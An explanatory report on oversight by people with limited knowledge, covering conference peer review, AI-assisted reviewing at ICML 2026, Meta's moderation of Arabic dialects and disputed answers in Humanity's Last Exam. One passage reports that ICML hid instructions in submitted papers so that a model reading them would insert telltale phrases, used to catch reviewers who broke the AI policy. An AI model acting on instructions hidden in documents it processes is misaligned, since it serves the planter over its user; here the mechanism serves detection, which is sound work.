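This also makes it hard to tell whether growth has damaged reviewing. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, used public scores from ICLR, a third large conference, to estimate how often two committees would have disagreed between 2017 and 2025. The estimates were between 20% and 25%, with no reliable trend, although submissions grew about 24-fold. They may be too low, because the same method underestimated disagreement in the 2021 NeurIPS experiment. A steady rate of disagreement also doesn't show that reviewers still know as much about the papers they get.

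Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence compared reviewers' scores with citations. They found no significant correlation among the 414 accepted papers (0.05) and a weak but real one among the 680 rejected papers they could trace (0.22). They concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. That may be too harsh, because accepted papers mostly have high scores, and a narrow range of scores tends to weaken a correlation. Citations also measure attention, which a sound but unfashionable paper may never get. Still, the result suggests that a quick decision to reject very weak work is easier to defend than a fine ranking of the rest.

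Reviewers' stated confidence correlated more strongly with the citations of accepted papers (0.25) than their scores did. Reviewers were supposed to base their confidence on how well they understood the paper and knew the relevant literature. But when two committees judged the same paper, their confidence ratings were correlated (0.39), so part of the rating must depend on the paper itself. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear writing makes reviewers more confident. If so, low confidence may mean that the paper went to the wrong reviewer or that it is badly written, and finding another reviewer fixes only the first problem.

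Late reviews in 2014 were shorter and less confident than the others, and their scores were higher. Perhaps hurried reviewers gave papers the benefit of the doubt. But reviewers who miss deadlines may differ from the rest, and the experiment was too small to show whether late reviews made the committees less consistent.

### Padded reviews and well-prepared novices

Area chairs use reviews to decide on papers, so they too may have to judge work they don't fully understand. Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023), in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, tested whether length alone makes a review look better. They took ten reviews from NeurIPS 2022 and made a longer version of each without adding anything useful, for instance by repeating the summary in other sections and copying in the paper's abstract. The average length rose from 268 words to 755.

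The researchers then randomly gave 458 reviewers and area chairs either the original or the padded version of one review, along with the paper. On a seven-point scale, the originals averaged 3.73 and the padded versions 4.29. If one person rated the padded version of a review and another rated the original, the padded version had a 64% chance of getting the higher score, with ties split evenly. Scores for whether the review covered everything it should rose the most, by 0.83 points on a five-point scale. Evaluators even thought the padded reviews showed a slightly better understanding of the paper.

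This is direct evidence that people rely on a surface cue, even people chosen because their own publications resembled the paper. Length influenced them, but not the moderately informed people in Wood and colleagues' persuasion experiments. One difference is that these evaluators were judging someone else's review of a paper they hadn't reviewed themselves, so checking it properly would have taken real work. They also knew their ratings had no consequences, and may have made less effort than usual. The trial had no group of outsiders, so it can't show whether people who don't know the field rely on length even more.

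The result also casts doubt on studies that use area chairs' ratings as gold labels for review quality. Authors' ratings are no more reliable. When Goldberg and colleagues compared reviews of similar length and quality, authors rated those that recommended accepting their paper about 1.4 points higher than those that recommended rejecting it.

Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues ran an experiment with novice reviewers at ICML 2020. They recruited students and recent graduates, mostly from five American universities, and asked each to write a trial review. Of the 134 who did, the researchers invited the 52 who wrote the best reviews to review for the conference. Only 12% of those invited would have met the publication and experience requirements for self-nominated reviewers. The researchers gave them a senior contact, examples of good practice and extra reminders, and asked them to fix problems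 common in their first drafts.

Area chairs, who didn't know which reviewers were novices, rated the novices' reviews 2.26 on average on a three-point scale, compared with 2.08 for the main pool. The novices were also more likely to take part in discussions and to update their reviews after the authors replied. So people with little experience are not necessarily poor judges. Conferences that select reviewers by their publication record would have turned most of these people away.

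But the novices had several advantages besides selection and mentoring. They had three papers each, compared with an average of 5.4 in the main pool. Their papers were also closer to their own work, with an average similarity score of 0.88, compared with 0.77, and they had bid for 99% of them, compared with 88%. Their reviews were about two-thirds longer, which may have raised their ratings whether or not the extra text was useful.

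The novices were new to reviewing but not especially unfamiliar with their subjects. They rated their own expertise slightly lower than other reviewers rated theirs, 2.83 out of 4 against 2.98, but were just as confident in their reviews. Nobody checked whether that confidence was justified. The experiment supports giving carefully chosen beginners a few papers that they understand, but not papers from other fields.

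### Does it help to be close to the subject?

Assignment software treats a closer match between reviewer and paper as a better one, but specialists may have rivals, friends and favourite methods in their own field. Research on grant applications has found that a close match affects reviewers' judgment in more than one way.

In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues describe a grant competition they ran at a research university, in which they randomly assigned proposals to evaluators, producing 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise, and also to highly novel ones. Specialists may see more of a proposal's faults, or they may hold work in their own field to an unfairly high standard. The scores alone can't show which explanation is right, because that would require knowing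 how good each proposal really was.

Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, studied applications to the National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of medical research in the United States. Li used later publications and citations to estimate the quality of each application, and counted an application as in a reviewer's area if the reviewer had cited the applicant's earlier work. Reviewers were better at telling strong applications from weak ones in their own area, but they also favoured that area. The benefit of their knowledge slightly outweighed the harm from their bias, so replacing them with more impartial outsiders could have made funding decisions worse.

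Boudreau and colleagues found that specialists were harsher towards work close to their own, while Li found them more generous. The settings may explain some of this difference. The evaluators in the competition didn't know who had written the proposals, whereas NIH reviewers did, and could favour people whose work they respected. The studies also measured closeness differently. Neither result therefore shows whether specialists at a machine-learning conference will be too harsh or too kind.

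Li's finding is the more useful one for deciding who should review, because Li compared reviewers' judgments with a later outcome. It gives some reason to prefer specialists and then deal with their bias. That is easiest when all the proposals come from one field, since adding half a point to every proposal doesn't change their order. It can change the result when different fields compete for the same money or conference places.

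The correction that Cortes and Lawrence used in 2014 wouldn't remove such a bias, because it estimates one level of leniency for each reviewer and applies it to all of that reviewer's papers. A reviewer who is harsh about their own subject and generous about others could look average. Conferences could instead assign each paper at least one specialist to check the details and one reviewer from a neighbouring field to judge whether the work matters to anyone else. Neither study tested such a mixed panel.

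### Reviewing with help from AI

Reviewers unfamiliar with a paper's field can now ask a language model to explain it. ICML 2026 tested what happens when a conference allows this. Its permissive policy let reviewers use models to understand papers and polish their writing, but not to judge a paper or draft a review. Its conservative policy banned models entirely. Of the 16,877 papers whose authors accepted either policy, the organisers randomly moved a tenth to the conservative one.

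The choice of policy made almost no difference to the decisions. Kim and colleagues found that the conference accepted 27.0% of the papers under the ban and 26.5% of those under the permissive policy. Reviewers' average confidence was 3.57 out of 5 under the ban and 3.55 without it, so permission to use AI didn't make them noticeably more confident. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7% longer, and area chairs rated them slightly higher. About half of the difference in ratings disappeared when the researchers controlled for length, as expected from the padding trial.

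The trial compared two policies, not reviewers who used AI with reviewers who didn't. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted at least one forbidden use. A program that detects AI text classed only 52% of a sample of reviews of papers under the ban as human-written, compared with 37% for the other papers. These percentages are rough because such programs often misclassify human reviews that a model has polished. ICML also hid instructions in the papers that made a model insert telltale phrases into its output. It caught 398 reviewers who had submitted papers, and rejected 497 of those papers as a penalty.

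Asking a model to look for faults may help more than asking it to explain, because human reviewers miss many of them. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at a large machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews mentioned an error the experimenters had inserted, while GPT-4, now an old model, could find certain such errors. In its 2026 review process, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence added a clearly labelled AI review to the human ones for each of 22,977 papers.

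King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found that on every measure they could construct, AI reviews were better than reviews by well-paid experts whose work editors and authors considered unusually good. They also cite two comparisons at medical journals with opposite results. In one, human reports on 119 articles raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT's. In the other, two editors who didn't know which reviews came from AI preferred the AI reviews of 40 cardiology manuscripts on five of seven criteria.

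An AI review could be most valuable for a paper that has no suitable human reviewer. But the area chair still has to decide what to do when the AI review reports a fatal error in a proof and a human reviewer calls the proof correct. An area chair who can't follow the proof needs the AI review to identify the exact step that fails, so that someone else can check it.

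## Meta's moderators and Arabic dialects they do not speak

Moderators who check posts for Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, often have less than a minute for each post and may not understand the dialect it uses. For years, the software that assigned posts to moderators sorted them mainly by language, so a joke from Morocco and a news report from Gaza could both count simply as Arabic.

### From an automatic flag to a human decision

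Software usually checks a post first. *Moderating Maghrebi Arabic Content on Social Media* (Elswah, 2024) describes how Facebook screens for support of terrorism. A program called a classifier scores each post on how likely it is to break the rules. If the score is high enough, the software can remove the post or show it to fewer people without human review. Among the remaining posts, those with the highest scores go to the front of a queue for human moderators. Users can also report posts. Sissons, Meta's director of human rights, writes in *An Independent Due Diligence Exercise into Meta’s Human Rights Impact* that the company also uses software to detect a post's language and find suitable reviewers.

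Most of these reviewers work for outside contractors. The moderators Elswah interviewed in North Africa said that applicants needed only moderate English and had to pass interviews with a recruiter and a psychologist. New moderators then trained for up to a month and took tests on the rules and on Arabic dialects. *Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025), a later comparison of four languages, reports that moderators found such tests easy to pass.

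One TikTok moderator told Elswah that they reviewed about 170 videos a day, with 20 seconds to a minute for each, and moderators sometimes sped up the videos to save time. Moderators in the later comparison described targets of 700 to 1,000 cases a day, which leaves 25 to 36 seconds per case in an eight-hour shift with a one-hour break. These targets may not be typical, since the same report cites Facebook figures that work out to about 200 posts a day per outsourced moderator.

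Moderators who don't understand a post may not be able to leave it for someone else, as a Wikipedia patroller can. *Moderating Kiswahili Content on Social Media* (Elswah, 2024) quotes a former moderator in Kenya who had to decide cases from Norway, the United States and Zimbabwe as long as they were in English, and who said, "You couldn't leave the ticket on the platform." *To let content be or not be* (Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas, 2025), which draws on interviews with 16 moderators in India, argues that demands for efficiency shape their decisions. Moderators may therefore misjudge posts in an unfamiliar dialect partly because they lack time.

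### Why "Arabic" is too broad a category

More than 400 million people in 22 countries speak Arabic, in many dialects. Elswah gives the example of *qar'a*, which means a bottle of water in Algeria and a pumpkin in Tunisia. Confusing these meanings is unlikely to lead to a ban, but other misunderstandings could. For example, the Kiswahili word *shoga* can mean "friend" in Tanzania but is more likely to mean "gay" in Kenya. A Kenyan moderator could mistake a Tanzanian's greeting for a comment on someone's sexuality or an insult.

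Many North Africans write Arabic in Latin letters and numbers, or switch between Arabic and French in one sentence. Some also leave the dots off Arabic letters to get past automatic filters. A moderator from the Gulf may struggle to understand a Moroccan post written in these ways, even if the topic is ordinary.

Sissons wrote in 2022 that Meta already had large, diverse Arabic teams, including people who understood the local context in Palestine. If so, the main question is whether the right posts reached them.

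### What went wrong in May 2021

In spring 2021, Palestinians protested against the eviction of families from the Sheikh Jarrah neighbourhood of East Jerusalem. The violence that followed included Hamas rocket attacks on Israel and Israeli airstrikes on Gaza, and largely ended with a ceasefire on 21 May. Civil society groups complained to Meta about restrictions on Palestinian speech and about a rise in antisemitic posts. On the advice of its Oversight Board, Meta commissioned a review from the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR). BSR interviewed staff and affected people, examined internal data and individual cases, and published its findings in September 2022.

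BSR's data showed more "over-enforcement" of Arabic content than of Hebrew content, relative to the number of speakers. Over-enforcement means false rejections, such as wrongly removed posts, and the penalties that follow. Meta's software also flagged potentially harmful Arabic posts at a much higher rate. On the busiest days the number of cases rose up to tenfold, and staff told BSR that Meta didn't have enough Arabic- and Hebrew-speaking reviewers to handle them. BSR did not publish the rates that would show the size of the gap between the languages, because the data did not meet its standards for detailed disclosure.

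Moderators also wrongly approved posts, including some that incited violence against Israelis. These errors are harder to count because nobody has a list of the harmful posts that moderators missed. BSR judged from internal documents and interviews that the problem was worse in Hebrew, largely because Meta had no Hebrew classifier for hostile speech and had just lost Hebrew-speaking staff.

BSR was more tentative in explaining the errors in Arabic. It suggested that posts "may not have been routed" to reviewers who understood the dialect, and that classifiers may make more mistakes with Palestinian Arabic. It asked Meta to investigate both possibilities. BSR reported no comparison between moderators who knew a post's dialect and moderators who didn't, which would have been the most direct evidence. *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta's Impacts in Israel and Palestine* (Allison-Hope, Vaughan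 and Andersen, 2022), a summary for BSR's website, dropped the "may" and gave insufficient routing by dialect as an example of unintentional bias.

BSR also could not establish how many posts in each language broke the rules. This matters because Arabic speakers can suffer more wrongful removals even if moderators are equally accurate in both languages. Suppose that, for every 1,000 speakers of each language, moderators review 100 Arabic posts and 40 Hebrew posts, and wrongly remove 10% of each. Arabic speakers then lose ten posts and Hebrew speakers four.

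Something like this could explain part of the gap, since Meta had an Arabic classifier for hostile speech but no Hebrew one. Meta's rules also drew on US lists of terrorist organisations, which included Hamas, the group governing Gaza. The rules made no exception for praise of a listed group's work in government, so a moderator from Gaza who understood every word of such praise would still have had to remove it. Unfamiliar dialects may well have caused many of the errors, but BSR's evidence can't show what share.

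### How one mistake reduced a user's reach

When moderators removed a post, the user could receive a strike. Strikes could make an account harder to find or push its posts lower in other people's feeds, and the penalties were especially severe under the rules on dangerous organisations. A moderator who misread one post could therefore reduce the audience for the user's later posts that broke no rules. BSR identified wrongful strikes as a key problem in May 2021.

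Users might not have known this was happening, because Meta told them when it made their account harder to find but not when it moved their posts down the feed. A successful appeal removed the strike, but users who didn't appeal kept it. Users could also have lost reach for other reasons. Instagram had two technical faults in early May, and Meta reduced the visibility of all repeatedly reshared posts in the region to lower the risk of violence.

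An employee in Meta's outsourced services added #AlAqsa to a list of blocked hashtags after copying terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade. This hid the hashtag from search results, although people were using it for the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam. BSR blamed a lack of oversight. Someone who knew the region would probably have spotted the problem, and Meta now requires in-house experts to approve such keywords. This review takes little expert time because new keywords are far rarer than new posts, and it is worthwhile because each keyword can affect thousands of people.

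### Meta's new routing system

BSR recommended that Meta continue its work on routing Arabic posts by dialect or region. In its formal response, Meta (2022) promised only to assess whether this was feasible. It was considering hiring moderators with a wider range of dialects, and had begun experimenting with a classifier that could recognise the dialect of a post.

A year later, Meta (2023) reported that it had reviewed two years of data and concluded that dialect routing would make decisions about the most serious Arabic content more precise. It warned that this would take time because it required a fundamental change in its systems. The work was still under way when Meta (2024) published its next update, though the company had adjusted its routing of Arabic posts after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 and the start of the war in Gaza. In an October 2024 letter published in ARTICLE 19's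 *Israel and Palestine* (2024), civil society organisations called Meta's action on BSR's findings insufficient.

Meta launched the system the following month. According to Meta (2025), the software detects a post's dialect, gives priority to moderators who are most likely to understand it, and adjusts to changes in demand. Meta expects the system to reduce errors, but its final update, in December 2025, does not include error rates from before or after the launch, the dialects the software can recognise, or the number of posts that reach a matching moderator. Meta marked the recommendation as complete, which means it will give no further updates.

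Meta could have tested the system by sending a random share of posts to moderators regardless of dialect and the rest to moderators who spoke the dialect. Native speakers could then have checked a sample of decisions from both groups without knowing which group had made each one. Some users would have had worse moderation for the few weeks of the trial, but no worse than before the launch.

Meta has also reduced the harm that some mistakes do to users, without helping moderators understand the posts. In 2023 it raised the number of strikes after which it restricts what a Facebook user can do from two to seven. In 2024 it reported that moderators would still remove unclear references to the most serious category of banned events and ideologies, but without giving the user a strike.

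### What moderators say about their mistakes

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an American non-profit that campaigns for digital rights, has studied moderation in four languages that have little high-quality text for training software: Tamil, Quechua (a group of indigenous languages in the Andes), Kiswahili and Maghrebi Arabic (the dialects of north-west Africa). Bhatia and Elswah (2025) wrote *Moderating Tamil Content on Social Media*, Thakur wrote *Moderating Quechua Content on Social Media*, and Elswah wrote the other two studies.

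| Language | Countries | Interviews | Users surveyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maghrebi Arabic | Morocco, Algeria, Tunisia | 14 | 111 |
| Kiswahili | Kenya, Tanzania | 23 | 143 |
| Tamil | India, Sri Lanka | 17 | 147 |
| Quechua | Peru, Ecuador, Bolivia | 15 | 161 |

The Quechua numbers come from subtracting the figures for the other three languages from the project's totals of 69 interviews and 562 survey responses. The interviewees included moderators, company staff, activists and people who post for a living. Six of the 14 people interviewed about Maghrebi Arabic were current or former moderators. The Arabic study also included five focus groups with users. Across the project, CDT discussed automated tools with 39 technical experts.

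Local organisations distributed the surveys, so the respondents were not a random sample of users. The surveys also can't show how often moderators make mistakes. About 41% of the Maghrebi respondents said a platform had removed or restricted their content, but some of that content may have broken the rules.

The interviews are more useful for understanding why mistakes happen. Arabic-speaking moderators at Meta and TikTok told Elswah that they received posts from any country in the region, whatever their own dialect. One said that most errors came from not understanding the language. This is one moderator's impression, and moderators may not learn about mistakes that nobody checks.

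Sometimes the quality analysts who checked moderators' work were no more familiar with a dialect than the moderators were. Contractors in Nairobi hired almost only Kenyans to moderate Kiswahili from across East Africa. One former moderator told Elswah about asking a quality analyst, also Kenyan, for help with Tanzanian posts. The analyst would advise making a decision and discussing it later in training. If the decision was wrong, the moderator's score went down.

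This arrangement can also make accuracy figures misleading. If a Kenyan moderator and a Kenyan analyst misread a Tanzanian phrase the same way, the analyst will mark the decision as correct. The contractor could then report high accuracy while Tanzanian users see frequent mistakes, so gold labels for a dialect need to come from people who speak it.

In the Tamil study, some moderators received posts machine-translated into English and were not told the original language, so they had little chance of realising that a strange phrase might be an idiom or a bad translation. Bhatia and Elswah also found that Tamil speakers often type in Latin letters or mix Tamil with English, and that Sri Lankan Tamil differs from the Tamil of India.

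Other complaints from Tamil speakers had less to do with language. Several said platforms had removed archive material about the Tamil Tigers, a defunct separatist group that some platforms treat as a terrorist organisation. One academic lost posts of newspaper clippings from the 1980s. A fluent moderator might have recognised the clippings as history, but a rule banning most references to the group would still have led to their removal.

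In Quechua, unfamiliarity often led to false approvals. Former moderators said they had worked from rules in Spanish, and that harmful Quechua posts stayed up when they used terms with no Spanish equivalent. Some users posted in Quechua to say things they expected platforms to remove in Spanish. Overseers who lack knowledge can therefore err in either direction, removing a phrase that resembles a threat or approving an insult they don't recognise.

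### How classifiers learn the same mistakes

Companies train classifiers on moderators' decisions about past posts. The classifier learns which words and patterns tend to go with removal, but it has no separate information about what a phrase means to the people who use it. If moderators often misread a phrase, the classifier learns the misreading, much as a reward model learns the shared biases of its raters.

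Suppose moderators have reviewed 1,000 posts containing a harmless Palestinian expression and wrongly removed 600 of them. A classifier trained only on these decisions will estimate a 60% chance that a new post with the expression breaks the rules. If it removes everything above 50%, it will remove every such post, although the moderators allowed 40% of them. If it requires 90% confidence, it will remove none automatically but may still send the posts to human moderators, who will wrongly remove about 60% of those they see and may add more bad examples to the training data.

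BSR thought it likely that Meta's Arabic classifiers had picked up human errors in this way, but did not measure it. The technical experts CDT consulted described a related problem with annotators, who are hired to label training data. Contractors often assign Arabic speakers to any dialect, although Elswah notes that annotators recognise their own dialect more reliably than others. North African users told Elswah that Instagram instantly hid comments containing "Allah Akbar" ("God is the Greatest"). People commonly use the phrase in prayer and to express joy, but it can also appear in terrorist material. A researcher at a social media company suggested that nobody who knew this had been present when engineers trained the model, which is plausible, but the researcher had not traced the cause.

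More data would help only if people who understand the dialect label it. Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha interviewed 22 AI experts who work on the same four languages for *Think Outside the Data* (2025), and also conclude that the problems go beyond a shortage of data. Routing posts to moderators by dialect requires a classifier to identify the dialect first. Short posts and posts in Latin letters may be hard to classify, and a wrong guess sends the post to a specialist in the wrong dialect.

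### What finer routing costs

Dividing moderators by dialect leaves fewer people to handle a sudden rise in posts in one dialect. Suppose a company has 100 Arabic moderators in five dialect teams of 20, and each moderator decides 60 posts an hour. Each team can handle 1,200 posts an hour and normally receives 960. If posts in one dialect double to 1,920 an hour, that team falls behind by 720 posts every hour. The other four teams could together handle 960 more posts an hour, but they can't help if they may only judge their own dialects.

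If all 100 moderators shared the work, they could keep up, but many posts would go to people who don't know the dialect. If posts in one dialect rose tenfold, as total cases did on peak days in May 2021, even the shared team would fall behind by 7,440 posts an hour. Meta pointed out in 2022 that finding and training more people with the right language skills takes longer than an emergency allows.

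Meta's system seems to be a compromise. It gives priority to moderators who speak a post's dialect but also responds to demand, so other moderators can presumably take over when the queue gets too long. Those moderators would do the least harm if they started with posts that depend little on dialect, such as graphic videos, and if their removals carried no strike until a dialect speaker confirmed them.

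JamiiForums, a Tanzanian platform with about three million users, assigns moderators to posts from their own countries, so Rwandans, for example, review posts from Rwanda. Digital rights activists praised the results to Elswah, but the study did not measure the platform's error rate. The approach is expensive because it relies much more on people than on software, and JamiiForums is far smaller than Facebook.

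Moderators who know a community well may also take sides in its conflicts, as scientists may favour their own field. A Palestinian or Israeli moderator may have relatives in danger, or may read an ambiguous post as a threat because of recent events nearby. BSR found no intentional bias among Meta's employees, but neither BSR nor CDT reported comparing decisions by moderators with different ties to the conflict.

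The nearest evidence comes from platforms that adapt their rules to local norms. TikTok moderators told CDT that they would remove a video of a woman in short sleeves if it came from a Gulf country but allow it if it came from Tunisia. Elswah and colleagues warn that such rules can silence people who challenge local norms, such as on women's rights or LGBTQ issues. Dialect routing doesn't require different rules for each country, but a moderator who shares the local norms might apply a common rule to fit them.

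Meta could limit this risk by having different people interpret a post and decide what to do about it. A dialect speaker could explain in a sentence what the post means and which words might mislead an outsider, and a second moderator with no ties to the conflict could then apply the rule. This takes two people's time, and the dialect speaker could still slant the explanation. For posts that could lead to violence or to a journalist losing their account, Meta could ask a dialect speaker with different loyalties for a second explanation, and send the case to a senior reviewer if the explanations conflict.

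## Five-minute reviews of expert questions for Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions for comparing AI models. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a data company, released it in early 2025, when leading models were scoring above 90% on some older tests. It has 2,500 questions, 41% of them mathematical, in more than a hundred subjects. A program marks each model's answers against the official ones.

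Anyone who uses the exam relies on its official answers as gold labels. Few people can check them, because the questions are meant to be at the limit of what specialists know. Even so, the organisers expected reviewers to spend only three to five minutes on each question.

### From 70,000 attempts to 2,500 questions

Nearly 1,000 people, mostly professors, researchers and holders of graduate degrees, contributed questions. Each question came with an official answer and a written explanation. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper about the exam.

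AI models screened the questions first. A question that called for an exact answer passed only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could still pass if one model got it right, since that might be a lucky guess. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), published in *Nature*, reports more than 70,000 attempts. About 13,000 questions passed the screening and went to human reviewers.

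The reviewers had graduate degrees and chose questions in their own fields, whereas large conferences use software to match reviewers with papers. In the first round, one to three reviewers scored each question and suggested improvements to its author. This left about 6,000 candidates. In the second round, organisers and reviewers chose which of these to include. They published 2,500 questions and kept a separate private set, which they can use to check whether models have memorised the public one.

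Under the review instructions in *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), reviewers didn't need to verify an answer if they lacked the knowledge or if it would take more than five minutes, and they could score a question as "unsure". Their main task was to judge whether the question met the guidelines, for example by being precise and difficult. A reviewer could therefore follow the instructions and still approve a question with a wrong official answer.

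A graduate degree in the right field may not help much with such narrow questions. One is about how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports, and another requires translating a Roman tombstone inscription in Palmyrene script. A biologist who studies yeast could reasonably choose the hummingbird question but be too unfamiliar with hummingbird anatomy to have any idea whether the official answer was right.

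Short reviews made it feasible to screen 13,000 questions. At three to five minutes per review and one to three reviews per question, the first round would have taken between 650 and 3,250 hours. Having two experts spend an hour each on every question would have taken 26,000 hours. But the organisers could have given only the final 2,500 questions this full check, which would have taken 5,000 hours. At $100 an hour, that would have cost $500,000, as much as the prize pool, and some questions would have needed more time.

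### Why the model screen let through wrong answers

The organisers wanted questions that were too hard for the models. But a model also "fails" when it gives the right answer and the official answer is wrong. Keeping only the questions that models fail therefore raises the share of questions with wrong official answers.

In the invented example below, authors submit 10,000 questions, and 5% have a wrong official answer. The models fail 15% of the sound questions. They also fail 95% of the questions with a wrong official answer, because they rarely make the same mistake as the author.

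| | Official answer right | Official answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Questions submitted | 9,500 | 500 |
| Questions the models fail | 1,425 | 475 |

Of the 1,900 questions that pass the screen, 475 have a wrong official answer. The screen raises the share of wrong answers from 5% to 25%, even though no author has become less careful. The 19% pass rate in this example is close to the real ratio of 13,000 questions to 70,000 attempts. That doesn't show that the other numbers are realistic, since nobody knows how many of the original submissions had wrong answers, and an author could make several attempts with one question.

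In general, if e is the share of submissions with a wrong official answer, w is the chance that the models fail such a question and c is the chance that they fail a sound one, the share of wrong answers after screening is:

e·w / (e·w + (1 − e)·c)

Better models make the problem worse because they fail fewer sound questions. If c falls from 15% to 5% in the example, only 475 sound questions get through, and half of the remaining questions have a wrong official answer.

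Human reviewers can reduce this share only if they are more likely to reject questions with wrong answers than questions with right ones. Reviewers who judge a question's clarity and difficulty without checking its answer may reject both kinds equally often, which would leave the share at 25%. They may also treat the models' failure on a question as evidence that the question is good, although that failure is only a surface cue.

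Question writers could also change a question and try again. Adding an obscure condition might make the question harder or make the official answer wrong, and passing the screen doesn't show which happened. Prizes and co-authorship gave writers a reason to keep trying until the models failed.

### FutureHouse's audit

FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, published an audit of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions in July 2025. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse used both human review and AI analysis. The audit found that 29% of the answers (plus or minus 3.7 points) directly conflicted with evidence in peer-reviewed papers. FutureHouse blamed the incentive to write questions that AI models would get wrong, which it thought had led to trick questions that confused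 even their authors and reviewers.

One of its examples asks which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a percentage of all terrestrial matter. The official answer is oganesson, which is in the last column of the periodic table with the other noble gases, such as helium and neon. According to Massey University's *Oganesson* (2017), researchers in Russia first made it in 2002, as a single atom. The question's writer presumably reasoned that no gas could be rarer than that. A model that answered radon, the rarest noble gas found in nature, would have been marked wrong, which would have helped the question pass the screen.

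FutureHouse objected that oganesson may be neither noble nor a gas. Researchers have made only about five atoms of it and have not measured its chemical properties. Calculations suggest that it would be a solid, and some chemists expect it to be too reactive to count as noble. MSUToday (2018), Michigan State University's news site, describes calculations in which oganesson's electrons barely form the distinct shells seen in other noble gases. FutureHouse also pointed out that published estimates of the amount of each noble gas on Earth leave out oganesson. An oganesson atom lasts only about a millisecond, so there was probably none on Earth for almost all of 2002.

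The official answer can still be defended. Massey University itself calls oganesson a noble gas, a term people sometimes use for every element in that column of the periodic table. But the answer also depends on counting one short-lived atom as part of terrestrial matter. It is more accurate to call the question ambiguous than to call its answer plainly wrong, though the exam's rules exclude ambiguous questions too.

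A chemist with five minutes to review the question could easily have approved it. A quick search would have confirmed that oganesson is in the right column of the periodic table and that researchers first made it in 2002. To find the problem, the chemist would have had to question what "gas" and "terrestrial matter" mean, or know about recent predictions for an element that hardly anyone studies.

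Another question, with more practical consequences, asks how long a single-dose ampoule of medicine remains usable once opened in a sterile environment. The official answer is one hour. FutureHouse read the relevant US standard as allowing an hour for vials but requiring immediate use of ampoules, and an independent expert agreed. FutureHouse also found a slide from a California pharmacy meeting that could easily be misread as applying the hour to both. A hurried reviewer who found the slide would have become more confident in the official answer, and a longer search would have helped only if it led to the standard.

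### How often do the experts disagree?

The organisers responded with estimates of their own, which they describe as rates of "expert disagreement".

| Estimate | Questions | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 29% (FutureHouse) | Chemistry and biology, text only | Answers that conflict with published evidence |
| 15.4% (organisers) | Sample from the whole public set | Expert disagreement after two rounds of auditing |
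| About 18% (organisers) | Biology, chemistry and health | Expert disagreement with several reviewers per question |
| 25% (organisers) | The same biology, chemistry and health questions | Questions to which at least one reviewer objected |

The 15.4% figure covers all subjects, including mathematics, so it doesn't contradict a higher rate in chemistry and biology. It also comes from a process in which auditors, organisers and the question's author discussed each objection until they agreed. The author may know more about the question than anyone else, but also has a reason to defend it.

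The organisers' accounts of this audit differ. Phan and colleagues describe expert reviewers who examined samples of 300 questions, while the *Nature* paper describes students from top American universities who examined samples of 200. If the sample was 200, chance could have moved the result by about five percentage points in either direction. A student who tries to solve a specialist's question may also miss errors that another specialist would notice.

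The 18% and 25% figures come from the same questions and differ only in how objections are counted. Counting every lone objection makes it more likely that one reviewer's mistake will cause a sound question to be counted as flawed. For example, if three reviewers each wrongly and independently object to 5% of sound questions, about 14% of those questions will receive at least one objection (1 − 0.95³). The organisers argue that discussion corrects such mistakes, because in several cases one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper or a basic concept that confirmed the answer, which the others had missed.

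But a lone objector can also be the only person who knows of the paper that refutes an answer, and a majority vote would then discard the best evidence. Asking what the objector knows and sending the question to someone who can check that point is therefore more useful than counting votes.

The organisers make two other arguments against taking the 29% at face value. Some answers come from contributors' own experiments, so outsiders may not find them in published papers. And some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option, but outside reviewers sometimes looked for proof that the answer was true in general.

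The second argument only partly explains a question about snakeflies, a group of predatory insects. The question is what the adults have been recorded eating, and the official answer is nectar. FutureHouse couldn't find a record of this. In the explanation, the question's author cites such records and adds that several of the other options involve species from New Zealand, where snakeflies don't live. That rules out those options but not fungus, which is also on the list, so a careful reader would still need some evidence about nectar.

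The first argument is a reasonable defence of individual answers, but it weakens the case for using them as gold labels. The *Nature* paper says that every question has a solution that is "unambiguous and easily verifiable", but also that outside reviewers often find it difficult to verify knowledge from contributors' research. If only the question's author can confirm an answer, people who use the exam have to trust the author. Other scientists would have to repeat the experiment, or at least see its data, before the answer could serve as an independent standard.

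The organisers also note that doctors often disagree about complex health questions, and that other well-known benchmarks have similar rates of disagreement. This suggests that better reviewing couldn't remove all disputes. Where specialists remain divided, benchmark organisers could accept more than one answer or drop the question, but they shouldn't mark a model wrong for taking one side.

### Repairing the exam

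After the release, the organisers ran a "bug bounty", inviting the public to report errors. They checked each report themselves, with help from the question's author where appropriate. According to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam*, the programme ended on 21 March 2025, and the organisers removed the confirmed errors. They also removed questions that were easy to answer with a web search, and finalised the set at 2,500 questions on 3 April.

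FutureHouse's audit came out three months later, so the bug bounty had evidently missed many disputed answers. The bounty relied on someone with the right knowledge happening to look at each question, much as Wikipedia relies on a patroller who can read a page's sources. FutureHouse released a smaller set of chemistry and biology questions that had passed its own checks, and the organisers announced HLE-Rolling, a regularly updated version. Updates let the organisers correct errors as people find them, but also make it harder to compare a new model's score with earlier ones.

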